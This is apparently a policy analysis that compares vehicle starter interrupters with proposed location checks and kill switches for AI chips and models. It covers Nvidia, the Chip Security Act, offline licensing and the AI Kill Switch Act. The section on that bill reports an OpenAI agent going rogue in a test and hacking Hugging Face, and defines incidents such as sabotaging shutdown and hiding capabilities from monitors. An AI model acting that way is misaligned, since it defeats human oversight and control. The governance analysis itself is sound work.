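Chinese companies also seem less worried than their government. The scale of the smuggling suggests that many wanted American chips enough to break the rules and do without a warranty. Most probably bought before a location check was a realistic prospect, so their purchases are better evidence of demand for the chips than of tolerance for tracking.

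Both sides in the American debate can use the H20 case. Critics of chip controls can point out that talk of tracking was enough to give Beijing an argument against a product that no one has shown to contain a tracker. Supporters can answer that leaving such controls out did not protect Nvidia from the accusation. CSIS, which is critical of the Chip Security Act, expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach. If Beijing will make the accusation anyway, Chinese reactions are a poor guide to whether a location check is worth having.

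The main purpose of these controls is to keep the most advanced chips out of China, so sales to China are also an odd measure of what the controls would cost. The customers whose trust matters most are in the countries where the United States wants to keep selling.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Less than a week after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips neither had nor should have such features. He was both reassuring Chinese customers and arguing against proposals in Washington.

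Reber argued mainly that a permanent control built into the hardware would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He said companies should protect their products with several independent layers, so that no single weakness is fatal. Industry and governments work together to remove hidden flaws that researchers find in processors, so he thought it made no sense to install one on purpose.

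He also argued that a kill switch would damage trust in American technology and so harm American interests. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner should not be driving.

Some people had cited phones, which owners can locate or wipe remotely, as a model for chips. Reber rejected the comparison because those phone features are optional software that the user controls. He did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and had agreed to.

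The distinction between a tool used for the owner and one used against the owner is sound, and it also separates an immobilizer from a starter interrupter. But Reber's example of a dealer with a remote control is less far-fetched than he made it sound. Borrowers who can't get better credit accept starter interrupters, so people do buy equipment that can be used against them if they need it badly enough. A small cloud company that can't get comparable chips elsewhere may be in the same position, whereas a Gulf state with billions to invest can bargain.

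In his post, Reber argues against off-switches, and much of his argument does not apply to a ping that cannot control the chip. Nvidia has since moved further from his position on consent. Its Fleet Intelligence software fitted his description of an acceptable tool while it was optional, but neoclouds outside the United States must now accept it if they expect to keep buying from Nvidia. The company still has no kill switch, but it evidently thinks these customers will accept compulsory monitoring.

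Nvidia also has a financial interest in this argument, because a shutdown requirement could reduce its sales even if the requirement made the world safer. That doesn't make Reber's security argument wrong, but his prediction about lost trust needs evidence from buyers.

### Lost sales or new markets?

Critics argue that buyers who fear the United States could switch off their chips will buy from other countries. CSIS argues that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit because customers may see their chips as less political, even if the chips are no better. Its main precedent is the F-35, an American fighter jet that depends on American software and support. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had backed away from or reconsidered purchases, partly over concerns about American control.

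The F-35 is a useful comparison because its buyers are friendly governments. The American office that runs the programme has denied that the jet has a kill switch, but buyers still worried because an air force that could not get software updates and spare parts would eventually be unable to fly it. A chip without an off-switch likewise leaves its owner dependent on the maker for updates, repairs and the next generation. Cost also deterred F-35 buyers, so it is hard to tell how many sales the fear of American control would have lost by itself.

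CSIS does not name any chip order that an American company has lost because of location verification or a proposed shutdown feature. Reactions in 2026 from buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe are hard to find, and there appears to be no documented case of one cancelling an order for this reason. Most buyers have little experience with these controls, since no law yet requires them and Nvidia's own requirement is days old. Large customers also tend to raise such concerns in private negotiations.

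Supporters argue that a government that can check where chips are will be willing to approve more sales. The Heritage Foundation presents location verification as a way to add accountability to export controls, and the June text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Secretary consider more flexible rules for chips with location verification. A data centre in Malaysia might then get its chips in weeks instead of months, or get chips whose sale Washington would otherwise block.

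Some evidence suggests that assurances can open markets. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted American oversight to get the chips. But the conditions did not depend on a location mechanism in the chip, and the approvals were part of a larger diplomatic and investment relationship. They show that Washington will trade access for oversight, but not that it would accept a location ping as sufficient.

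Malaysia has also cooperated. Since July 2025 it has required companies to notify the government and obtain a permit before exporting or transhipping American AI chips. Malaysia runs this control itself, through paperwork, and a government may be much happier to police its own companies than to have them policed through an American server. Still, the rule suggests that at least one important Southeast Asian customer would rather accept some supervision than lose access.

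Washington could also tighten its rules regardless of what checks on the chips show. The November 2026 rule required licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries just as Nvidia was expanding its monitoring. If buyers accept checks and still face the same restrictions, the supporters' argument will lose much of its appeal. Congress could strengthen the argument by linking the restrictions to the checks, for example with faster licensing for any data centre that has passed its checks for a year. CSIS favours a voluntary scheme that would similarly reward companies for verifying who uses their chips.

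The direct cost of location checks is small compared with what either side thinks is at stake. CSIS cites an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, plus less than $1 million for the firmware. Suppose a maker exports 500,000 chips a year at $30,000 each, for $15 billion in sales. If distrust reduced those sales by 1%, the maker would lose $150 million, 12 times the highest estimate for the servers. A 1% gain from newly approved customers would add the same amount. The effect on buyers therefore matters far more than the cost of the system, but nobody has measured it.

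Shutdown threatens buyers' trust more than location checks do, and the average loss understates the problem. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a foreign government will permanently disable its chips. If any shutdown came at the end of a year, a chip with a four-year life would give about 3.94 years of use on average, a loss of 1.5%. A discount of about $450 on a $30,000 chip would offset that average loss.

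But the buyer would most likely lose nothing, and otherwise it would lose all of its chips at once rather than 1.5% of its computing power, probably during a crisis in which it needed them. A company that rents out chips might accept the discount, but a defence ministry or a hospital system probably would not, for much the same reason that Norway worries about getting 60% of its buses from countries it can't rely on.

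Such a buyer could keep using American chips but follow Norway's approach and buy enough from another country to keep essential services running. This gradual loss of the customers who care most about independence may be the most realistic form of the critics' prediction, but it depends on whether those customers have another supplier. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, would fall under the same law. Huawei sells AI chips, but buying them would mean exchanging dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, and the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using some of them could break American export rules.

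Buyers will have more choices if other countries learn to make competitive chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to controlling AI through its hardware. Ansari also warns that these controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip production, and that this period is ending. The survey cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. If a badly designed switch encouraged governments to pay for rival chips, it could shorten the period in which any such control would work.

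Nvidia's new requirement should soon provide better evidence than the H20 did. Neoclouds in Southeast Asia, Europe and the Gulf now have to accept monitoring that American companies can still refuse. Comparing their orders over the next year with those of American neoclouds would show whether a compulsory location check drives customers away. The comparison would need some care, because the November export rule affects some of the same companies. It could not show how buyers would respond to an off-switch, which no AI chip maker has yet asked them to accept.

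## Which safeguards have limited abuse, and do the chip proposals include them?

Nevada now forbids most of the practices that borrowers complained about to its legislators in 2013. A lender there may not disable a car until a payment is 30 days late, and must give the borrower a warning, a number to call and a way to start the car in an emergency. The proposals for AI chips contain few such limits. Two are engineering designs that do not settle the legal questions. The Chip Security Act does not call for shutting chips down, but it offers little help to a company that a location check wrongly flags.

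Lenders usually justify an interrupter by citing the borrower's signature, but some borrowers have not knowingly agreed to the device. Erin Hayes, the North Carolina borrower, did not know her car had one until it would not start, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. A signature also can't justify what a lender does outside the contract, as when USASF disabled the cars of people who had paid. Some states have therefore set terms for the devices by law.

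### Nevada and California

Nevada's legislature rejected bills on interrupters in 2013 and 2015 before passing one in 2017. California acted earlier. Its legislature's *AB 1447* (2012) found "inadequate protections" for buyers' safety and privacy. Auto Dealer Today reports that the first draft would have banned the devices, but dealers' associations lobbied against the bill and the final version regulated them instead. Three years later the legislature doubled the maximum fine and lengthened the warning period, and the longer period is now in the state code on FindLaw.

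The main terms of the two laws, taken from the statutes, are:

| | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most car lenders and long-term lessors | "Buy here, pay here" dealers only |
| Earliest shutdown | 30 days after a missed payment was due | No minimum in this section |
| Warning | At least 48 hours | Five days for weekly payments, ten for others, then a final warning at least 48 hours ahead |
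| Emergency use | At least two starts per payment cycle, each for at least 24 hours | At least 24 hours after the shutdown |
| Stopping a running engine | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Breach is a deceptive trade practice | Misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,000 |

Nevada's law closely fits the known complaints. CAG disabled Mary Bolender's van when she was three days late, and USASF disabled cars after five days. Both would now be illegal in Nevada, where lenders must wait 30 days. T. Candice Smith spent hours waiting for someone to restore her car. The law requires lenders to name a person with authority to restore a car and to provide a toll-free number, according to the text on FindLaw, but it doesn't require that person to answer at night.

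The agreement about the device must be a separate document from the loan contract, and the borrower can't waive any of these protections. The lender may not charge for the device during the loan, and Public.Law's *NRS 598.9717* requires the lender to pay to maintain and repair it.

Nevada also treats a lockout as "constructive repossession", so the lender takes on the legal duties that come with taking the car. Nicole Munro, a lawyer who advises makers of the devices, told Pew that this has a drawback. In other states a lockout does not appear on the borrower's credit report as a repossession, which she considers important for consumers. Her point is fair, but a legislature could impose the duties without having the lockout reported as a repossession.

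California's law provides for more warning and lets the buyer choose to get it by call, email, text message or a signal from the device. But while the section requires the dealer to tell the buyer at the sale that warnings will come, it does not separately require the dealer to send them. A buyer who got no warning would probably have to argue that the dealer had broken a written promise.

The fine may not deter much either. The court in the USASF case accepted $500 as the harm from one wrongful lockout. If California fined dealers the full $2,000 for fewer than one in four violations, the average fine per violation would be less than that $500.

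Pew reported that only about half a dozen states had such laws by 2018. Most required 24 or 48 hours' notice, and New York made lenders disclose the device by certified mail. None of the six states Pew named is in the Southeast, where USASF did business, which helps explain why the case against the company relied on a general federal ban on unfair practices.

Even the most protective of these laws, Nevada's, would exclude a comparable sale of chips. It does not cover vehicles for business use, or loans from the vehicle's manufacturer or its affiliates. A data centre is a business, and the chips' manufacturer is the party most able to disable them.

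### Do lenders obey?

Nobody appears to have published a count of violations in any of these states, or inspected a sample of lenders. The complaints about emergency codes that Atta-Krah cites date from 2014, before Nevada's law, so they do not show how lenders behave under it. PassTime, a manufacturer, told Pew that it conforms to state laws, but lenders decide when to use its devices.

A borrower who can't start her car may not know that the lender disabled it too early. To check, an investigator would need the time of the shutdown command and the payment record as it stood then. Nevada requires makers and providers to put a unique identifier on every device and keep records about it for as long as it is likely to last, according to Counsel Stack's *Nevada § 598.9716*. This helps trace a device, but a log of every shutdown and the reason for it would be more useful for catching a dishonest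 or careless lender.

Some limits need less policing because they are built into the equipment. Nevada requires lenders to use devices designed and installed only to prevent a car from starting. A lender can break the 30-day rule with a click, but it would need different hardware to stop a moving car. By the same reasoning, location-check software that cannot halt a chip is a better safeguard than a promise never to halt one.

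### Stopping a car that is already moving

The vehicle rules are strictest where a mistake could kill someone. United Nations Regulation No 116 does not allow an immobilizer to engage while the engine is running, except in parked emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, that need the engine to power their equipment. A malfunctioning immobilizer also must not interfere with the vehicle's normal operation. In the United States, Colorado bars lenders from stopping a vehicle when that would endanger the people inside, Pew reports.

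OnStar's Stolen Vehicle Slowdown is one of the few services designed to act on a moving car, and General Motors restricted its use when it announced the service in 2007. After the owner has reported the theft, police must have the car in clear view before they request the slowdown. They must also confirm that it is the stolen car and that conditions are safe before OnStar sends a signal to reduce engine power. The car then slows gradually while the driver can still steer and brake. Owners could decline this feature and keep the rest of the service.

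Police in Visalia, California, used OnStar's slowdown procedure in October 2009 after an armed man took a Chevrolet Tahoe. OnStar slowed the car during the chase, and officers caught the man after he ran away. One successful case can't show how often the procedure prevents mistakes, and GM does not appear to have published a count of slowdowns or errors.

This power is narrow because the owner, the police and the company all have to act. Each has different information, so if one makes an error, the others have a good chance of catching it before the car slows.

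Disabling a chip during a long calculation is somewhat like disabling a car on the road, although it is rarely dangerous in itself. Offline licensing lets the chip's owner see when the license will expire and save the work first, which an unexpected shutdown command would not allow.

### The impaired-driving law

Americans have also been arguing about a supposed kill switch that needs no outside command. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires the Transportation Department to mandate technology in new passenger cars that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation." The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or both, but it must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into a tube. Congress cited an estimate that such systems could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

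Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has led the opposition. He objects that a machine would decide whether people may drive their own cars, with no hearing first. Some critics also claim that the police or the government could switch cars off remotely. The law creates no such power and does not require cars to accept outside commands or report their drivers. But it doesn't prohibit these features, and it leaves open who may see the data. The phrase "kill switch" misleads people about who would stop the car, though that distinction may matter little to a sober driver whose car won't move.

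Errors are the more serious objection. If Americans start 500 million car journeys a day, say, and the technology wrongly blocks one sober driver in 100,000, it would strand 5,000 people every day. The law contains no emergency override and no way to challenge a wrong result, although the department could include both in its rule.

Massie has twice tried to stop the department from spending money on the requirement. The House rejected his first amendment by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023 and his second by 268 to 164 in January 2026. Another Republican, Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, has proposed repealing the requirement. The department's road safety agency missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and by the January vote it had published only an early request for comments. No car has to have the technology yet, and carmakers will get at least two years to comply once a rule is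 final.

In 2021 Congress set a deadline for technology that was not ready. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act avoids this mistake. According to Huizenga, its main requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Ping-based location verification probably meets that test, but embedded off-switches do not, because nobody has built them.

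### Dividing the power to stop a chip

GM's three-party procedure depends on OnStar's employees following it. Cryptography can make a similar rule harder to break. A controller can split a signing key among several people or organisations so that a signature is valid only if a minimum number of them take part. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, protects that system's master key in a related way, by requiring at least three of seven trusted volunteers to attend the ceremony at which it uses the key.

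The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that Petrie and several colleagues proposed in 2025 also allow for shared control. A secure processor beside the AI chip would enforce agreed rules, and changing those rules could require signatures from several governments.

Under command shutdown, requiring more signatures makes abuse harder because more people have to agree to stop a chip. But a chip under expiring permission needs the signatures to keep running, so each additional required signer can stop it by not signing.

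Suppose five organisations hold shares of a key. If a licence needs *k* of their signatures, *k* dishonest organisations could license a smuggled chip, and 6 − *k* could block a lawful one by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures lets any one organisation block every licence. If one signature is enough, someone who bribes a single organisation can license any number of smuggled chips. Requiring three signatures means that either abuse needs three organisations.

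That protection works only if the organisations decide independently. If three of the five were American, one order from the US government might control all three. A foreign buyer would not want any one government to have power over three of them. But the US government might not accept a scheme in which three foreign organisations could license a chip that it believed was in Shenzhen.

The regulator could instead renew licences automatically and require several signatures only to stop renewing them. This would protect lawful owners from one official's mistake or a deadlock among the signers. But the server that renewed the licences would need a complete key, and anyone who stole that key could license smuggled chips. The choice depends partly on whether the regulator fears wrongful shutdown more than smuggling, and no chip proposal has yet settled it.

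### Which safeguards do the chip proposals include?

The table below compares the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act with Petrie's two designs. "Absent" means the proposal does not address the safeguard or leaves it undecided.

| Safeguard | Chip Security Act | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Partial: illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", but the Secretary can add countries | Partial: chips missing at an inspection, given as an example | Absent |
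| Notice to the holder | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent operator | Absent: the server need only be "trusted" | Partial: a regulator decides, not the chip maker | Absent |
| Several parties needed to authorize | Absent: other departments are only consulted | Absent | Partial: a group of countries is one possible authoriser |
| Public log | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Appeal | Absent, and ordinary court review is excluded | Absent | Absent |
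| Compensation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Emergency exemption | Absent: the waiver concerns competitiveness and national security | Absent | Partial: reserve ways to deliver licences in an outage |
| End date | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Petrie, who was designing circuits and firmware and left the law to others. It is also unfair in places to the Act, which doesn't require a shutdown and so has less need for an emergency restart. But the Commerce Department could treat an unexplained failure as a reason to investigate a company or refuse it further exports.

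The Act's most important weakness is that it provides no appeal. It applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to the new rules. That section exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies in court. A company accused of breaking the rules would still get a hearing before the department could fine it. But if a data centre in Malaysia lost its supply after a false alert, the new rules would give it no right to see the evidence, correct the record or get an answer by a certain date. By contrast, a Nevada borrower whose car is disabled gets the phone number of someone who can turn it back on.

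The same clause applies the export law's confidentiality rules. These should help protect the location data companies hand over, but they also make it harder for outsiders to learn how often the checks are wrong. Without naming any company, the department could publish how many chips were checked, how many failed and how many of those were later cleared. CSET's independent operator would be well placed to collect those figures.

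The trigger for a report has also become looser. A July 2025 draft from the Office of Rep. Huizenga would have required exporters to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June 2026 text lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. The department can therefore require a report without evidence of smuggling, and a broken connection can cause the failure as easily as a smuggler can. The time allowed for repairs will determine how many of the reports involve honest companies.

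More safeguards would require more staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031 under the March version of the bill, assuming Congress provides the money. An appeals office would add to that cost, but the addition would be small compared with the billions of dollars in sales that the rules would affect.

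Congress could add most of these safeguards to the Act later, but an end date for a system of expiring licences has to be part of the design. If the law behind offline licensing lapsed and the regulator closed, nobody would sign new licences and every chip would eventually halt. The regulator could prevent this by issuing each chip a large final licence. To run for five years at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a chip would need a licence for about 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles, about 240 times as many as Petrie's sample licence allows.

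That solution would not work with embedded off-switches, because the first power cut would reset the security blocks, and they would not accept the same licence twice. Unless designers included a permanent release, someone would have to keep signing new licences for as long as anyone used the chips, even if no government still wanted to control them.

### A bill to shut down AI models

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill proposed a much more direct power over AI than the chip proposals do, and it targeted models instead of chips. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

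Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the system, cut off particular users or shut it down entirely. After a "covered incident", the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so, acting through the director of CISA and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

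Part of that trigger is precise. Incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system's concealment of its capabilities or past actions from a monitoring mechanism.

But the final category, a "loss-of-control scenario", covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It requires no deaths or damage, and AI systems often do things their developers did not intend. An official who couldn't prove $100 million in losses might rely on this category instead. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but a court could apply that standard only after the shutdown.

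The definition might not cover the event that prompted the bill, because it excludes what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agent went rogue during a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent which had reached another company's systems was no longer in one. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a test affects outsiders.

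The bill has several safeguards that the chip proposals lack. The company must tell users about the order and how it may affect them, as far as practicable. The Secretary must report the order and the reasons for it to Congress. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

These remedies may come too late to save the company much money. The request does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, it counts as refused. A company could therefore wait a week for a decision, and a system at the bill's revenue threshold normally earns about $9.6 million in that time. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order and sets no date on which an order expires. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

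The customers could lose more than the company. A hospital or power utility that depended on the system would have no right of its own to object. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, including whether operations could move to a backup or an earlier version of the system. It does not guarantee an exemption for emergency services. Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes an August 6 interview in which the sponsor was still pressing for a vote by the end of the year.

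The bill would leave the switch with the developer. A government order would go to people who know the system and could point out that officials had named the wrong model or that a hospital was using it. OnStar's staff are in a similar position when the police ask them to slow a car. With an embedded off-switch, whoever signs the licences could stop a data centre without anyone there having to carry out the order.

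## Where does the comparison between vehicles and AI chips fail?

Judging by vehicles alone, we would overestimate how long a lock on an AI chip would hold and underestimate how much damage a mistake could do. We would also underestimate the alternatives to locks, because a regulator can visit a data centre and count the chips, whereas a lender has to deal with thousands of scattered cars. The biggest difference is that a lender wants its money back, while some supporters of chip controls want to prevent a catastrophe, which affects how much power over the hardware seems reasonable.

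### The holder's money and time

An attacker trying to defeat a chip's off-switch may have far more money than a borrower trying to bypass a starter interrupter at home, perhaps with help from a friend who is good with cars. Petrie wants his embedded off-switch to withstand a billion-dollar project, which could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, over three times the price of a $30,000 chip.

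Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licensing would mostly interfere with software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded private groups could physically attack selected chips. A state could take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. Ansari also thinks Petrie's 40,000 transistors per security block may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

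The vehicle evidence therefore gives too optimistic a picture of chip controls. How much too optimistic depends on whether an attacker must defeat each chip separately or can defeat the design once. Ansari proposes that chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find, as in nuclear inspections. That would help only where inspectors can get in, which might be possible in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen.

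### What a wrongful shutdown costs

Stopping a single chip by mistake is much less serious than stranding a driver. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years loses about $21 of its value for each day it is disabled, while a wrongful lockout by USASF did $500 of harm.

But a single mistake may affect many chips. If a controller wrongly halted 100,000 chips, the owners would lose about $2.1 million of chip life a day. Within two days, their losses would exceed the damage from all of USASF's wrongful lockouts. This estimate excludes losses to people who depended on the chips' work.

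Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that contain its processors. The list somewhat overstates the danger of disabling chips remotely, since the proposals mainly concern data-centre chips and many of these machines have their own processors. But a hospital could still be affected if it rents computing from a data centre. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that an AI system is difficult to shut down while it is doing a critical task, such as driving, that something else must take over. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that shutting down a whole chip would also disrupt unrelated work on the same system.

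Ansari describes a gentler version of offline licensing in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That might let an operator save its work, but a service running that slowly has stopped for most practical purposes.

A large cloud company can move urgent work to other chips, while most borrowers have no second car. Small errors would therefore do less harm with chips than the vehicle record suggests, but large errors would do more, because spare chips don't help if the same controller has halted them too.

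### Who can refuse the terms?

Large buyers of AI chips have more power to resist controls than subprime car borrowers do. A borrower usually accepts the interrupter or goes without the car, while a large cloud company can hire lawyers, have engineers examine the software and buy elsewhere. A state can also put pressure on the chip maker directly, as China did when it summoned Nvidia over a suspected tracking function. Chip makers have political influence too. CPO Magazine reports that the Trump administration let Nvidia export the H20 again after intense personal lobbying by Jensen Huang.

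The vehicle record overstates what these powerful parties would have to accept. If anything, they may weaken a control until it does little. Small foreign cloud companies are much closer to the borrower's position. They have little hope of negotiating over Fleet Intelligence, which will also serve Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

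A foreign company whose chips were wrongly disabled would have less recourse than a borrower whose car was. A federal agency sued USASF in an American court on its customers' behalf, but a Malaysian company that lost its chips through an American official's mistake would have to rely on its own government to complain. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement for this reason, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states, cannot switch those sites off remotely.

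### Chips that an inspector can visit

Regulators have less need of remote lockouts than lenders, who use them partly because sending someone to find a car is slow and expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In CSET's simulations, pings cost less than inspections, but neither method needs an off-switch.

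*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated periodic inspections as having no technological obstacles. It gave its lowest rating, for methods without a working prototype, to both controls built into chips and location tracking through the chip. The rating for location tracking now looks too pessimistic for commercial use, since Nvidia sells a working system, but it may still be right for a system that has to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

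Inspectors can count chips but can't see what the chips are calculating. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical trace that would tell them apart. Inspectors also need the host country's permission. A remote switch would add the most in places that refuse inspectors, but there whoever holds the chips also has the most time and freedom to defeat it.

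### A few makers, for now

AI chip design is concentrated in a few companies, whereas many companies make interrupters and thousands of lenders operate them. A government would therefore have fewer companies to regulate, and could cover a larger share of chips than the vehicle record suggests. But a single failure could also do more damage. The attack on Texas Auto Center could reach only the dealership's 1,100 customers with the device, while one faulty update or stolen key could affect a large share of the world's AI chips.

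This concentration may not last. Ansari reports that Taiwan's TSMC dominated manufacturing of the most advanced processors in 2023, with Samsung and Intel its only competitors. Assessments of China's chipmaking vary widely. One source in Ansari's survey puts it generations behind in key areas, while another describes chips close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites an economic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development and very loose ones let evasion continue.

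Car owners wanted immobilizers to protect against thieves, so carmakers didn't have to fear losing sales by installing them, and no country had much reason to build cars without them. But several countries would have a reason to build AI chips that the US government can't disable, whether or not hardware controls reduce chipmakers' sales in the next few years.

### From collecting debts to pausing AI

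A lender can do well with a vehicle lock that works most of the time. The business may be profitable if nine in ten late borrowers pay, and a payment a month late is still worth having. A government trying to slow a rival's military can also gain from partial success, since fewer chips mean less computing power.

Preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI system is much harder. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that supports halting advanced AI development, writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Suppose smugglers have brought 450,000 chips into a country and a control stops 90% of them. If one organisation could gather the other 45,000, it would have a number within Barnett's range.

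Disabling chips late may also achieve nothing. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access can copy it, and a few chips are enough to run it. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. An investigator can take two weeks to investigate suspected smuggling, but not if the chips will finish training a dangerous model tomorrow. The vehicle record is therefore much too optimistic a guide to what disabling chips late would achieve.

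*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using offline licensing to pause AI development. A national regulator or treaty body could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse them when the risk was high. The paper acknowledges that a firmware version of the licensing would be easy to tamper with, and that a developer might split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay within the limit.

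The length of the licence is another problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second. If it averages 30% of that, 100,000 of them would reach the limit in just over nine hours. Petrie's sample licence lasts almost eight days, long enough for about 20 such runs.

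To be sure of stopping a run of that size partway, the regulator would have to license about nine hours of work at a time. A nine-hour failure at the licensing office would then halt every chip without a spare licence, but giving each chip a spare would double the time before a pause took effect.

Scher and colleagues rely more on monitored facilities than on licences. Their agreement would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be kept in such a facility, and inspectors would have continuous access at first. At the same 30% rate, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level above which the agreement requires approval, and more than six years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

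These limits would become less useful as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in roughly one to four years. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limits, restrict research into better methods, or both. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, which would mean controlling people as well as machines.

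A pause should also let people keep using existing AI systems, but a licence that only counts operations doesn't separate training a new model from running an old one, so withholding it stops both. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check that the chips have no power. This would require no new chip technology, but countries would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

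Barnett also wants the next generation of chips to work only if they can securely prove their location. Buyers who accept a location check today have some reason to ask whether passing it will later be required to use the chip.

### How far can the stakes justify the power?

No reasonable government would let lenders halt every car in a country to collect debts. A lender can sue a borrower who doesn't pay, and a court can make a lender compensate a stranded borrower. The argument for a similar power over AI chips is that some harms from AI would be impossible to repair. Sastry and colleagues argue that preventive controls make sense when the harm would be too large for whoever caused it to pay for.

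Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction. If a chip control reduced that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, eight million of the world's roughly eight billion people. Even many wrongful shutdowns would do little harm by comparison. Barnett adds that there may be no clear warning before it is too late to act, so governments should prepare the controls before they are sure they need them.

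This is a serious argument, and it would justify much more than a car lender could ask for. But the 10% figure rests on expert judgement, since there are no past cases to count. The switch would also have to improve on what inspectors and power cuts could achieve without it. Nobody has built such a switch, and a state might defeat it, so it is hard to be confident of an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point.

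The argument also doesn't extend to every use of the switch. Sastry and colleagues write that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high", and suggest limiting it to particular kinds of AI development, for example where speed matters most. Recovering a few smuggled servers would not meet that standard. A government that obtained the switch to prevent extinction could still use it in a trade dispute, unless both the law and the design prevented that.

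### Higher stakes also make misuse more tempting

Those who control AI chips would probably behave worse than the vehicle record suggests, because they could gain far more from abuse. CAG wanted just over $389 from Mary Bolender when it disabled her van, and USASF wrongly disabled thousands of cars with little to gain from each one. A government that could halt a rival's data centres during a crisis might gain an advantage worth billions of dollars, or win a war.

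High stakes also make safeguards harder to keep. An official who believes that a delay could kill millions of people will not want to wait for an inquiry or an appeal. Even a sincere official could use the same argument to defend almost any extension of the power, and secrecy would make it harder for others to check whether the danger was real.

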